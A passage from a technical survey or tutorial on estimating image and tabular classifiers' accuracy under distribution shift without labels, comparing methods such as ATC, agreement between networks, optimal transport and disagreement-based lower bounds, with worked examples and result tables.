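- **Mild corruption raises accuracy.** Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, saw this in tests of 13 models, even as the probabilities that the models gave to the possible answers became less reliable. They had selected questions on which corruption changed the predictions, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary data. Counting changed answers helps to detect it. If noise corrects 40 of 1,000 answers and spoils 30, accuracy rises by one point, although 70 answers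 have changed between right and wrong.

- **The predicted classes differ from those on every noisy set.** If a classifier calls between 75% and 85% of images "deer" at every severity but only 50% in deployment, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. The mix of species may have changed, or a new background may be causing a particular mistake.

- **The OOD detector flags noise far more easily than real shifted data.** Checking this requires some images from another source, such as a new camera, but not their class labels. If the detector flags far fewer of them than of the noisy copies, a true positive rate measured on noise will make the estimated shift rate too low.

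## Estimating accuracy without synthetic sets

Several estimators need no altered images, so they can replace a noise-based estimate or be used to check it. Most of them use the classifier's class probabilities on the deployment data. Others compare the classifier's predictions with those of other models.

### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the average of the confidences with a count.

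1. Measure the classifier's error rate on the labelled validation set.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of validation examples with confidence below it equals the error rate.
3. Take the share of deployment examples with confidence above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose ten validation predictions have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45, and the ones at 0.88, 0.66 and 0.45 are wrong. The error rate is 30%, so the threshold should have three confidences below it, as 0.70 does. If ten deployment predictions have confidences of 0.98, 0.91, 0.85, 0.77, 0.71, 0.67, 0.60, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.38, five are above 0.70 and the estimated accuracy is 50%. Thresholds of 0.665 and 0.735 fit the validation data equally well but give estimates of 60% and 40%, though the choice hardly matters with thousands of examples.

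Mean confidence on the same ten predictions gives 68.5%, and the simple difference of confidences gives 59%. Splitting the validation data at 0.70 gives 59.5%, because six of the seven predictions above the threshold and one of the three below it are right. ATC instead counts every prediction above the threshold as right and every one below it as wrong. Neither is true even on the validation data, where the prediction at 0.88 is wrong and the one at 0.58 is right, but these two mistakes cancel. In general,

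estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of predictions above the threshold and wrong − share below the threshold and right

If two of the five deployment predictions above the threshold are wrong and one of the five below it is right, the true accuracy is 40%, but ATC estimates 50%. ATC therefore works with poorly calibrated confidence as long as there are about as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it.

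Garg and colleagues also replaced confidence with negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest. The next table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of this version in percentage points, after temperature scaling on in-distribution data. "Two networks" means training a second network from a different random start and estimating the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

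| Shifted data | Splitting by confidence | Mean confidence | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments | 10.8 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
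| Living-17, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. It can be compared directly with splitting because both methods used the same classifiers and data. The results suggest that accuracy within each confidence range usually fell, as it did in the Aries tests. ATC allows for some of this fall, because each prediction that drops below the threshold lowers the estimate by a whole correct prediction. In the ten-example case, the same drop would lower the splitting estimate by only about half a correct prediction.

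The last three rows use ImageNet classes grouped into broader ones. Estimation errors were much larger on subtypes absent from training. These subtypes also cause problems for noise-based estimates. Temperature scaling helped in most cases, but on artificial ImageNet corruptions it raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model by current standards. Disagreement between two copies of the model predicted its errors poorly, perhaps because both started from the same pretrained weights and made many of the same mistakes.

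Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is exact in a simple case with two features, one that determines the class and one that is only correlated with it. The estimate stays correct when that correlation becomes stronger or weaker. But if the first feature also covers a narrower range in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Agreement between networks

Agreement between networks is more useful with many networks than with two. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that when many classifiers are plotted by their accuracy on in-distribution data and on a particular shifted dataset, the points often lie close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class, often follows nearly the same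 line and can be measured without labels.

The lines are straight after a probit transform (Φ⁻¹), which converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

1. Collect several networks trained on the same data.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the validation inputs and on the deployment inputs.
3. Transform the agreement values and fit a line, Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(validation agreement) + b.
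4. Put each network's validation accuracy into the same line to estimate its deployment accuracy.

The table compares the two lines for six shifts, where x is the transformed value on in-distribution data. R² is the squared correlation, and the last two columns give the MAE in percentage points. The agreement method in the table is a refined version of the procedure.

| Shifted data | Accuracy line | Agreement line | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
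|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84x − 0.22 | 0.86x − 0.21 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77x − 0.29 | 0.84x − 0.23 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95x − 0.31 | 0.97x − 0.27 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.95x − 0.16 | 0.95x − 0.12 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.37x + 0.05 | 0.38x + 0.08 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.70x − 0.04 | 0.41x − 0.09 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

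A network with 92% validation accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.92) = 1.405. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives 0.839 × 1.405 − 0.226 = 0.953, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83.0%. The accuracy line gives 78.6%, so the estimate is about 4 points too high, even though the agreement points lie almost perfectly on a line. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line gives 84.1% and the accuracy line gives 83.3%.

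A practitioner can compute the R² of the agreement line without labels, and a low value suggests the accuracy estimates may be unreliable. Agreement and accuracy were both scattered on the tissue and camera-trap images, and the estimates were off by about 5 points. ATC did much worse on both datasets, but plain mean confidence did slightly better than agreement on the camera traps, with an error of 4.5 points.

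The refined version also uses how much each particular network agrees with the others. For networks A and B, it computes

r(A,B) = Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) + a × (mean of the two Φ⁻¹(validation accuracies) − Φ⁻¹(validation agreement))

If the two lines match, r(A,B) is the average of the two networks' transformed deployment accuracies. Adding a third network, C, makes it possible to calculate each network's transformed accuracy separately. A's is r(A,B) + r(A,C) − r(B,C). If these three quantities are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, A's transformed accuracy is 0.90, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 82%. With more networks, least squares gives the best fit to all the pairs.

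Baek and colleagues used at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for ImageNet-V2. A team with one classifier can instead compare copies of it saved during training, which gave errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The method is only for neural networks, because agreement between other classifiers, such as random forests, may follow a different line from accuracy.

### When better validation accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

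Mistakes in the training labels can reverse the relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in 30 classes. They chose the images so that the region of the world was a misleading cue to the class, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive without the wrong labels, and positive but weaker among networks that did not fit every wrong label, for instance because training had stopped early.

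A network can only memorise a wrong label by using details that have nothing to do with the class, which the paper calls nuisance features. The memorised details do little harm until a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features. Under their conditions, a shift turns a correct positive prediction into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

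Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest score before the shift. With τ = 0.05, M = 0.1, γ = 1, σ = 1 and C = 2, the probability is at least 22% for 50 nuisance features and at least 99% for 100.

In simulations with wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. These experiments concern accuracy, so they don't establish whether the reversal would appear in a plot of agreement. The agreement method is risky for a network with 100% training accuracy on labels known to contain mistakes.

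### Confidence and the spread of predictions

Confidence-based estimates can miss a common failure in which the classifier confidently assigns almost everything to a few classes. The combined score that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023 responds to this as well as to low confidence. Put the class probabilities into a matrix P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes. The score is

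nuclear norm of P / √(min(n, k) × n)

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in independent directions. Three small examples, each with four inputs and two classes, show how it works.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs certainly deer, two certainly fox | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| All four certainly deer | 1.0 | 0.71 |
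| All four 50% deer, 50% fox | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Mean confidence is the same in the first two cases, but the score is lower when every prediction is "deer".

Converting the score into an accuracy still requires a line fitted on labelled sets, so the score improves the regression on synthetic sets more than it replaces those sets.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* compares 12 scores by the R² between each score and accuracy across many test sets. Averaged over four groups of tests, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for mean confidence. Much of the difference came from a few networks. For ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet images, R² was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and only 0.409 for ATC. On corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects, ATC had a slightly higher R², at 0.985 against 0.975 for the nuclear norm. A high R² means that a line fits well, but it doesn't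 give the error in percentage points on a new dataset.

The combined scores work less well when class frequencies are very unequal, because a good classifier's predictions are then unequal too. Mean confidence was still related to accuracy in the paper's tests on unbalanced data. The paper also used the scores to rank networks on camera-trap images in 182 classes. The rank correlation with actual performance was 0.912 for mean confidence, 0.876 for the nuclear norm and −0.415 for a score based only on the spread of predictions, so that score tended to rank better networks lower.

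### Matching predictions to known class proportions

If the class proportions in deployment are known, optimal transport can compare the predictions with them, which removes the need to guess whether an uneven set of predictions is a mistake. Optimal transport is a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

1. Write down one label for each deployment input, with the classes in the same proportions as in the validation data.
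2. Pair every prediction with one label. The cost of a pair is the largest difference between the predicted class probabilities and the label, which has probability 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest.
3. Find the pairing with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a radar classifier decides whether each echo comes from a target or from clutter, such as reflections from waves. It gives four echoes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being targets, so it predicts "target" for all four. Mean confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. If half of all echoes are clutter, two of the four labels must be "clutter", and the pairing that best matches the classifier's probabilities gives them to the last two echoes. The classifier gave the four paired labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.60, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.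 The true accuracy is 50%, because two of the four "target" predictions must be wrong.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, prove that mean confidence is the same calculation with the classifier's own predictions as the labels. Those labels always give the lowest possible cost, so the transport estimate of the error rate is never lower than the estimate from mean confidence. They also describe a version that applies a threshold to the costs and, as in ATC, they choose the threshold on the validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four costs in the example count as errors, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

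Their test data came from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, which recorded ships and buoys in calm to rough seas over four days in November 2022. They divided the recordings into 71 groups, trained a classifier on one group and estimated its error rate on each of the other 70. They did this for eight training groups, which gave 560 estimates. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points. Each range of true error rates has equal weight in the average, so the many easy recordings do not outweigh the hard ones.

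| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Splitting by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC (entropy version) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Confidence-based methods generally missed the worst failures, because the classifier stayed confident while its mix of predicted classes drifted from the true mix. The transport methods were much more accurate, but they had extra information. Zang and colleagues assume that the class proportions stay about the same and only the clutter changes. If all four echoes in the example were targets, the true error rate would be zero, but the transport estimate would still be 40%. Optimal transport is therefore a poor choice at a camera trap where the mix of species may have changed, unless one can first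 estimate the new mix.

### Recalibrating for tables and clinical measures

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which estimates the performance of binary classifiers on tabular data by combining importance weighting with calibration.

1. Use a domain classifier to compute an importance weight for each validation record.
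2. With those weights, fit a function on the validation records that converts the model's scores into probabilities of a positive outcome.
3. Apply the function to the scores of the deployment records.
4. Use the resulting probabilities to calculate the expected numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind.

Consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Suppose 90% of the validation patients with a score of 0.8 are younger and 10% are older. Of these patients, 85% of the younger ones return, but only 55% of the older ones do. Ordinary calibration converts the score to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.82. If half of the deployment patients with a score of 0.8 are older, PAPE's weighted calibration converts it to 0.70. PAPE can therefore correct for a change in the mix of patients within a range of scores, which splitting by confidence alone would miss.

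The last step also gives measures other than accuracy, which matters when one outcome is rare. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) estimates such measures from scores that are already calibrated. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, with an average probability of 0.70, and the other 900 have an average of 0.02. The expected counts are 70 correct alarms, 30 false alarms and 18 missed patients. Accuracy is 95.2%, and sensitivity, the share of returning patients that the model flags, is 70/88 = 80%. If the true average among the 900 is 0.03, the model is expected to miss 27 patients. Accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, but sensitivity falls to 72%. An estimator that is good enough for accuracy may therefore be too rough for a clinical measure such as sensitivity.

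Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) prove in a preprint of the same title that, as with mean confidence, the error in estimated accuracy is at most the remaining calibration error. In the published tests on more than 900 combinations of model and US census data, PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, the F1 score and AUROC, a measure of ranking quality. Białek and colleagues give no guarantee under concept shift or when deployment contains kinds of record missing from the validation data. For such records, *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes flagging inputs too far from the training data for their confidence to be reliable.

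In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) tested binary classifiers on simulated data under covariate shift. Mean confidence estimated accuracy better than more complex methods in many cases, but the best method depended heavily on the case.

### An outside model as a reference

The methods so far all rely on the classifier itself or on networks trained on the same data, which may make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* introduces fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP), which also uses a general model such as CLIP, trained on a very large collection of images and captions.

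1. Run both models on the deployment images. Choose a temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's, because CLIP's raw outputs are nearly the same for every class.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, with more weight for the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products. The sum is high when the two are confident about the same class.
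4. Choose a threshold for this sum on the validation data, as in ATC, and count the deployment images above it.

Suppose the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of showing a fox and a 20% probability of showing a deer. The score is 0.65 if CLIP gives 70% for fox, and 0.54 if it gives 70% for deer. With a threshold of 0.6, FRAP counts the prediction as right in the first case and wrong in the second.

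The paper tested several of the methods on the same 18 groups of data, using networks saved at different stages of training. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for five of the groups and the average over all 18.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, natural | Satellite images | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by confidence | 6.9 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
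| Mean confidence | 2.0 | 11.5 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| ATC (entropy version) | 13.8 | 12.7 | 19.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 13.8 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 12.4 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

FRAP had the lowest average error, only 0.2 points below optimal transport, and was the best method on six of the 18 groups. It did very well on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects CLIP recognises easily, and poorly on handwritten digits.

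When the researchers replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so an outside model alone is not a good substitute for labels.

These results also differ sharply from those of Garg and colleagues. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, ATC's error was 2.9 points in their tests and 12.7 here. On MNIST, the error of mean confidence was 14.8 points in their tests and 2.0 here. Differences in the networks, such as how long they were trained, may explain much of the discrepancy.

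### Choosing a method and a cross-check

A second estimate is most informative when it relies on a different assumption from the first. In the five-class radar test, mean confidence, splitting by confidence, difference of confidences and ATC had average errors between 31 and 38 points, and all of them generally underestimated the classifier's error rate. Their rough agreement therefore didn't show that they were right, as was also the case with the three types of noise. Agreement between networks or an outside model is a better check than ATC on an estimate from noisy copies matched by confidence, because both use information other than the classifier's confidence.

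| Method | What it needs besides validation labels and deployment inputs | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by recorded conditions | The same records in both datasets | Accuracy within each condition stays the same | An unrecorded property changes |
| Proxy sets with added noise | A choice of corruption and severity | The classifier responds to noise as it does to the real shift | New backgrounds, subtypes or places |
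| ATC | Nothing more | Confident errors and unconfident correct predictions stay in balance | New subtypes; classifiers that stay confident when wrong |
| Agreement between networks | At least three networks, or saved copies from one training run | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Scattered agreement; memorised wrong labels may break the relation |
| Nuclear norm | Labelled shifted or synthetic sets for fitting a line | The line also holds for the deployment data | Very unequal class frequencies |
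| Optimal transport | Class proportions in deployment | The assumed proportions are correct | Label shift |
| PAPE | Enough deployment records to train a domain classifier | Covariate shift, with similar records in both datasets | Concept shift; new kinds of record |
| FRAP | A general model that knows the classes | The outside model is right in some cases where the classifier is wrong | Subjects that the outside model recognises poorly |

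## Checking an estimate, and what cannot be known without labels

Every estimator covered so far has known failures, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid them. Without an assumption about the shift, even perfect knowledge of the labelled source and of how often each input occurs in deployment does not determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, so collecting more unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem.

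Without labels, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the correct labelling rule. Suppose a method could give the accuracy of any classifier that separates deer from foxes. Take a group of similar images and two classifiers that differ only on this group, where one labels every image "deer" and the other labels every image "fox". The method would show which classifier is more accurate, and therefore which label is more common in the group. Repeating this for every group would reveal how to label all the deployment data. Unlabelled images don't contain that information, so it has to come from an assumption.

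### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

The classifier that recognises 95% of deer and 60% of foxes provides an example. On a validation set of 800 deer and 200 foxes, 90.5% of its "deer" predictions and 75% of its "fox" predictions are right. At a new site, it predicts "deer" for 620 of 1,000 images and "fox" for 380. Suppose, for simplicity, that images with the same prediction are indistinguishable to every method. At least two worlds fit these data:

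| World | Correct "deer" predictions | Correct "fox" predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 561 of 620 | 285 of 380 | 84.6% |
| Label shift | 380 of 620 | 360 of 380 | 74.0% |

Any estimator that uses only the validation data and the unlabelled images gives the same estimate in both worlds. The safest estimate is halfway between the two true accuracies, which is off by 5.3 points in each world. If concept shift is also possible, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

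Either assumption is enough to determine the accuracy. Under covariate shift, similar inputs have the same mix of labels in deployment as in the validation data, provided that these data include every kind of input found in deployment. Under label shift, the classifier behaves the same way within each class, and the new class proportions can be calculated from its predictions. A site with 40% deer gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 62% "deer" predictions, as observed. For a similar example with two normal distributions, Garg and colleagues prove that a method that is correct under one assumption is wrong under the other.

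Unlabelled data can't show which assumption is right, but a few labels often can. Of 20 "deer" predictions, about 18 would be correct under the first assumption and 12 under the second.

### A lower limit on accuracy

When overestimating accuracy would be dangerous, a reliable lower limit may be more useful than a best guess. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) obtains such a limit by training a second classifier, the critic, to disagree with the first.

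1. Train the critic to agree with the original classifier on in-distribution inputs and to disagree with it on deployment inputs.
2. On held-out inputs, measure how often the two disagree in deployment, and subtract how often they disagree on in-distribution data. The result is the disagreement discrepancy.
3. Add the discrepancy and a margin for sampling error to the classifier's validation error.

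With probability at least 1 − δ,

deployment error ≤ validation error + discrepancy + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n and m are the numbers of held-out in-distribution and deployment examples.

In the two-world example, the critic achieves the largest discrepancy by disagreeing with every "fox" prediction. It disagrees with the classifier on 38% of deployment images and 16% of validation images, a discrepancy of 0.22. The validation error is 0.12, so accuracy is at least 1 − 0.12 − 0.22 = 66%, which is true in both worlds. With 2,000 examples from each source and δ = 0.01, the sampling margin is 0.08, which reduces the lower bound to 58%. With only 68 deployment images, the margin would be 0.20.

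The limit is valid if the true labels give a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because the critic is trained to make the classifier fail, and the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. They also assume that one labelling rule applies to both datasets, which excludes concept shift.

The tests covered 11 image datasets. The critic was a linear classifier that used either the original network's internal features or its logits. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which make the features of the two datasets hard to tell apart. An estimate counts as safe if it does not exceed the true accuracy.

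| Method | MAE in percentage points | Share of safe results |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% |

The logit version's estimates are typically 15 points too low, so someone relying on them may reject a classifier that is good enough. The ordinary estimators are closer on average but usually too high. With domain-adversarial training, the share of the logit version's estimates that were safe fell to 75%, because such training removes the differences that a critic needs.

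*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightened the limit by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on deployment inputs that resemble in-distribution ones. In the paper's tests, the average error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the safe share fell from 99% to 93%.

A poorly trained critic can make the limit too tight. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that with more than two classes, training with the original loss can fail to find the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The paper's replacement loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 tests. With either loss, the limits failed more often than the stated rate when δ was small, so a limit with a nominal 1% risk of failure may carry a higher risk.

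### Validation against a set of plausible shifts

Another type of guarantee covers every shift up to a chosen size. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) provides one for conformal prediction, which produces lists of possible classes. The method loosens the threshold for including a class so that coverage, the share of lists that contain the correct class, stays at, say, 95% for every distribution within a distance ρ of the validation data.

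One of their distances is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared relative change in probability. If coverage on the validation distribution is b, the lowest possible coverage within distance ρ is

b − √(2ρb(1 − b))

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.01, ordinary coverage of 95% could fall to 91.9%. Guaranteeing 95% requires a threshold that gives about 97.3% coverage on the validation data.

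The same formula gives a lower limit on accuracy, because a prediction, like a list, is either right or wrong. The camera-trap classifier had an in-distribution accuracy of 0.91, so setting ρ = 0.01 gives a limit of 0.87. Its accuracy on images from other cameras was 0.31, and ρ would have to be about 2.2 for the limit to be that low. The limit is therefore guaranteed only if ρ is large enough for the actual shift.

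Cauchois and colleagues choose ρ by searching the validation data for large subsets with poor coverage, reasoning that future data may shift at least as much as existing data vary. They call this method heuristic. It may work well when future data are a new mix of familiar cases, but if the data come from a new camera, variation among familiar cameras may not show how different the new one will be.

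In tests on newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary conformal prediction had coverage of 88% on CIFAR-10, where the target was 95%, and 80% on ImageNet, where the target was 90%. The robust lists had higher coverage and were not much longer.

### Testing for an unacceptable drop

Sometimes the decision depends only on whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy on new data is lower than test accuracy by more than a chosen margin.

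1. On separate labelled data, fit a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a prediction is correct from 12 signals, such as confidence, entropy and the gap between the two highest logits.
2. Average these probabilities over the test data and over the deployment data.
3. Use a one-sided statistical test to check whether the deployment average is above the test average minus the margin. If it is significantly above, call the classifier suitable. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

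The burden of proof is on the classifier, so a small sample usually gives an inconclusive result instead of false reassurance.

Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 tests on satellite images, with a margin of zero. Accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter never approved the classifier in those cases. It sometimes wrongly approved the classifier when the drop was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, it approved the classifier in over 80% of cases.

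The statistical test accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the estimated probabilities. The method also covers only covariate shift, and its guarantee requires the probabilities to be calibrated on the deployment data. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and correcting the margin:

corrected margin = chosen margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on deployment data

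If the regression overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and 4 points in deployment, a margin of 5 points becomes 2.

### Checks in order of cost

The cheapest check uses labels that one already has. Hide the labels from one real condition, such as a site, run the whole procedure to estimate accuracy there, and compare the estimate with the true accuracy. Unlike simply testing the classifier at a held-out site, this measures the error of the estimate. The classifier and the detector must not have used data from that site. Five sites might give these results:

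| Held-out site | Estimate | True accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 82% | +3 |
| B | 80% | 74% | +6 |
| C | 86% | 88% | −2 |
| D | 75% | 61% | +14 |
| E | 83% | 79% | +4 |

The mean absolute error is 5.8 points, but the largest error is 14. Even if a sixth site is similar to these five, there is a one-in-six chance that its error will be the largest. Subtracting the average overestimate of 5 points would not have made the estimate for site D safe. Rosenfeld and Garg tried a similar adjustment to the ordinary estimators, tuning it on all but one dataset to reach a chosen share of safe results. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted estimators fell slightly short of that share, and their average error rose above that of the critic-based limit.

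The next check is to hold out a family of corruptions, for example by fitting the relation between confidence and accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions and then predicting accuracy on noise. This check needs more computing time but no new labels. A large error is a good reason to reject the method, but a small error is weaker evidence in its favor, because the regressions of Guillory and colleagues did well on new corruptions but failed on ImageNet-A.

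Comparing estimators that rely on different assumptions takes more work, because someone has to build the second one. If their accuracy estimates are 0.80 and 0.64, at least one is off by 0.08 or more. Agreement is less informative because both estimates may be too high. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the ordinary estimators usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when true accuracy was lower. An estimate below the critic's lower limit would also suggest a problem.

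Labelling a random sample of deployment data costs the most but tests the estimate directly. At an accuracy of 75%, 100 labels give a margin of ±8.5 points and 300 give ±4.9. A sample of 100 would probably reveal an error like site D's but not one like site E's.

### Labelling the flagged inputs

When only a few inputs can be labeled, labeling those that the OOD detector flags doesn't directly measure accuracy on shifted data, because some flagged inputs are false alarms. For example, if 52 of 100 randomly chosen flagged inputs are correctly classified, 0.52 estimates accuracy on all flagged inputs, including the false alarms.

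With the rates from the earlier detector tree (a shift rate of 0.3, a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8), the detector flags 27% of all inputs correctly and 14% by mistake, so only 27/41 = 66% of the flagged inputs are shifted. If accuracy on the false alarms is 0.91, then

0.52 = 0.66 × accuracy on shifted inputs + 0.34 × 0.91

which gives an accuracy on shifted inputs of about 0.32. The standard error of the 0.52 is √(0.52 × 0.48/100) = 0.05, and dividing by 0.66 raises it to about 0.08. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.73. Using 0.52 instead of 0.32 would give 0.79.

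This calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on in-distribution inputs that the detector flags as on those it doesn't. But false alarms are often unusual images that are harder to classify. If accuracy on them were 0.79, as in the same tree, the result would be 0.38. The calculation also assumes that the shifted inputs the detector misses are as hard to classify as those it catches.

An error in the TPR matters more. If the detector caught only 60% of shifted inputs, the same flagged share of 41% would imply a shift rate of 0.53, and overall accuracy would be 0.64 instead of 0.73.

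Labelling some unflagged inputs as well removes the need for all these assumptions. The detector's error rates no longer matter, because its verdict only divides the inputs into two groups. Suppose the network correctly classifies 92 of 100 randomly chosen unflagged inputs. Overall accuracy is then 0.41 × 0.52 + 0.59 × 0.92 = 0.76, with a margin of ±0.05. A simple random sample of 200 inputs would give a margin of ±0.06.

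### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference makes a small labelled sample more precise by using a model's guesses on a large unlabelled one. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use it to estimate accuracy, with the classifier's confidence as the guess:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on labelled sample + λ × (mean confidence on unlabelled data − mean confidence on labelled sample)

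The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the formula ignores the unlabelled data.

Suppose the classifier gets 65% of 200 labelled deployment images right, with a mean confidence of 0.77. On 10,000 unlabelled deployment images, its mean confidence is 0.75. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.65 + (0.75 − 0.77) = 0.63. The labelled images were apparently a little easier than usual, and the formula corrects for this. The classifier's overconfidence does not bias the estimate, because it raises both means by the same amount on average.

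The standard error is

√(variance of (correct − λ × confidence)/n + λ² × variance of confidence/N)

where n and N are the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples, and "correct" is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The better the confidence distinguishes right from wrong predictions, the smaller the first term. One can choose λ to minimise the standard error, and if confidence is uninformative, the best λ is close to 0.

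In tests on ImageNet, Boyeau and colleagues found that the method increased the effective number of labels by about 50%. For the 200 images in the example, this would reduce the margin from ±6.6 points to ±5.4. The guesses can also come from another model, such as a language model that labels the data, and the labelled sample corrects for that model's average error.

The labelled and unlabelled samples must come from the same distribution, though the classifier's training data can come from anywhere. Using validation labels with λ = 1 turns the formula into the simple version of difference of confidences, which assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident on both datasets.

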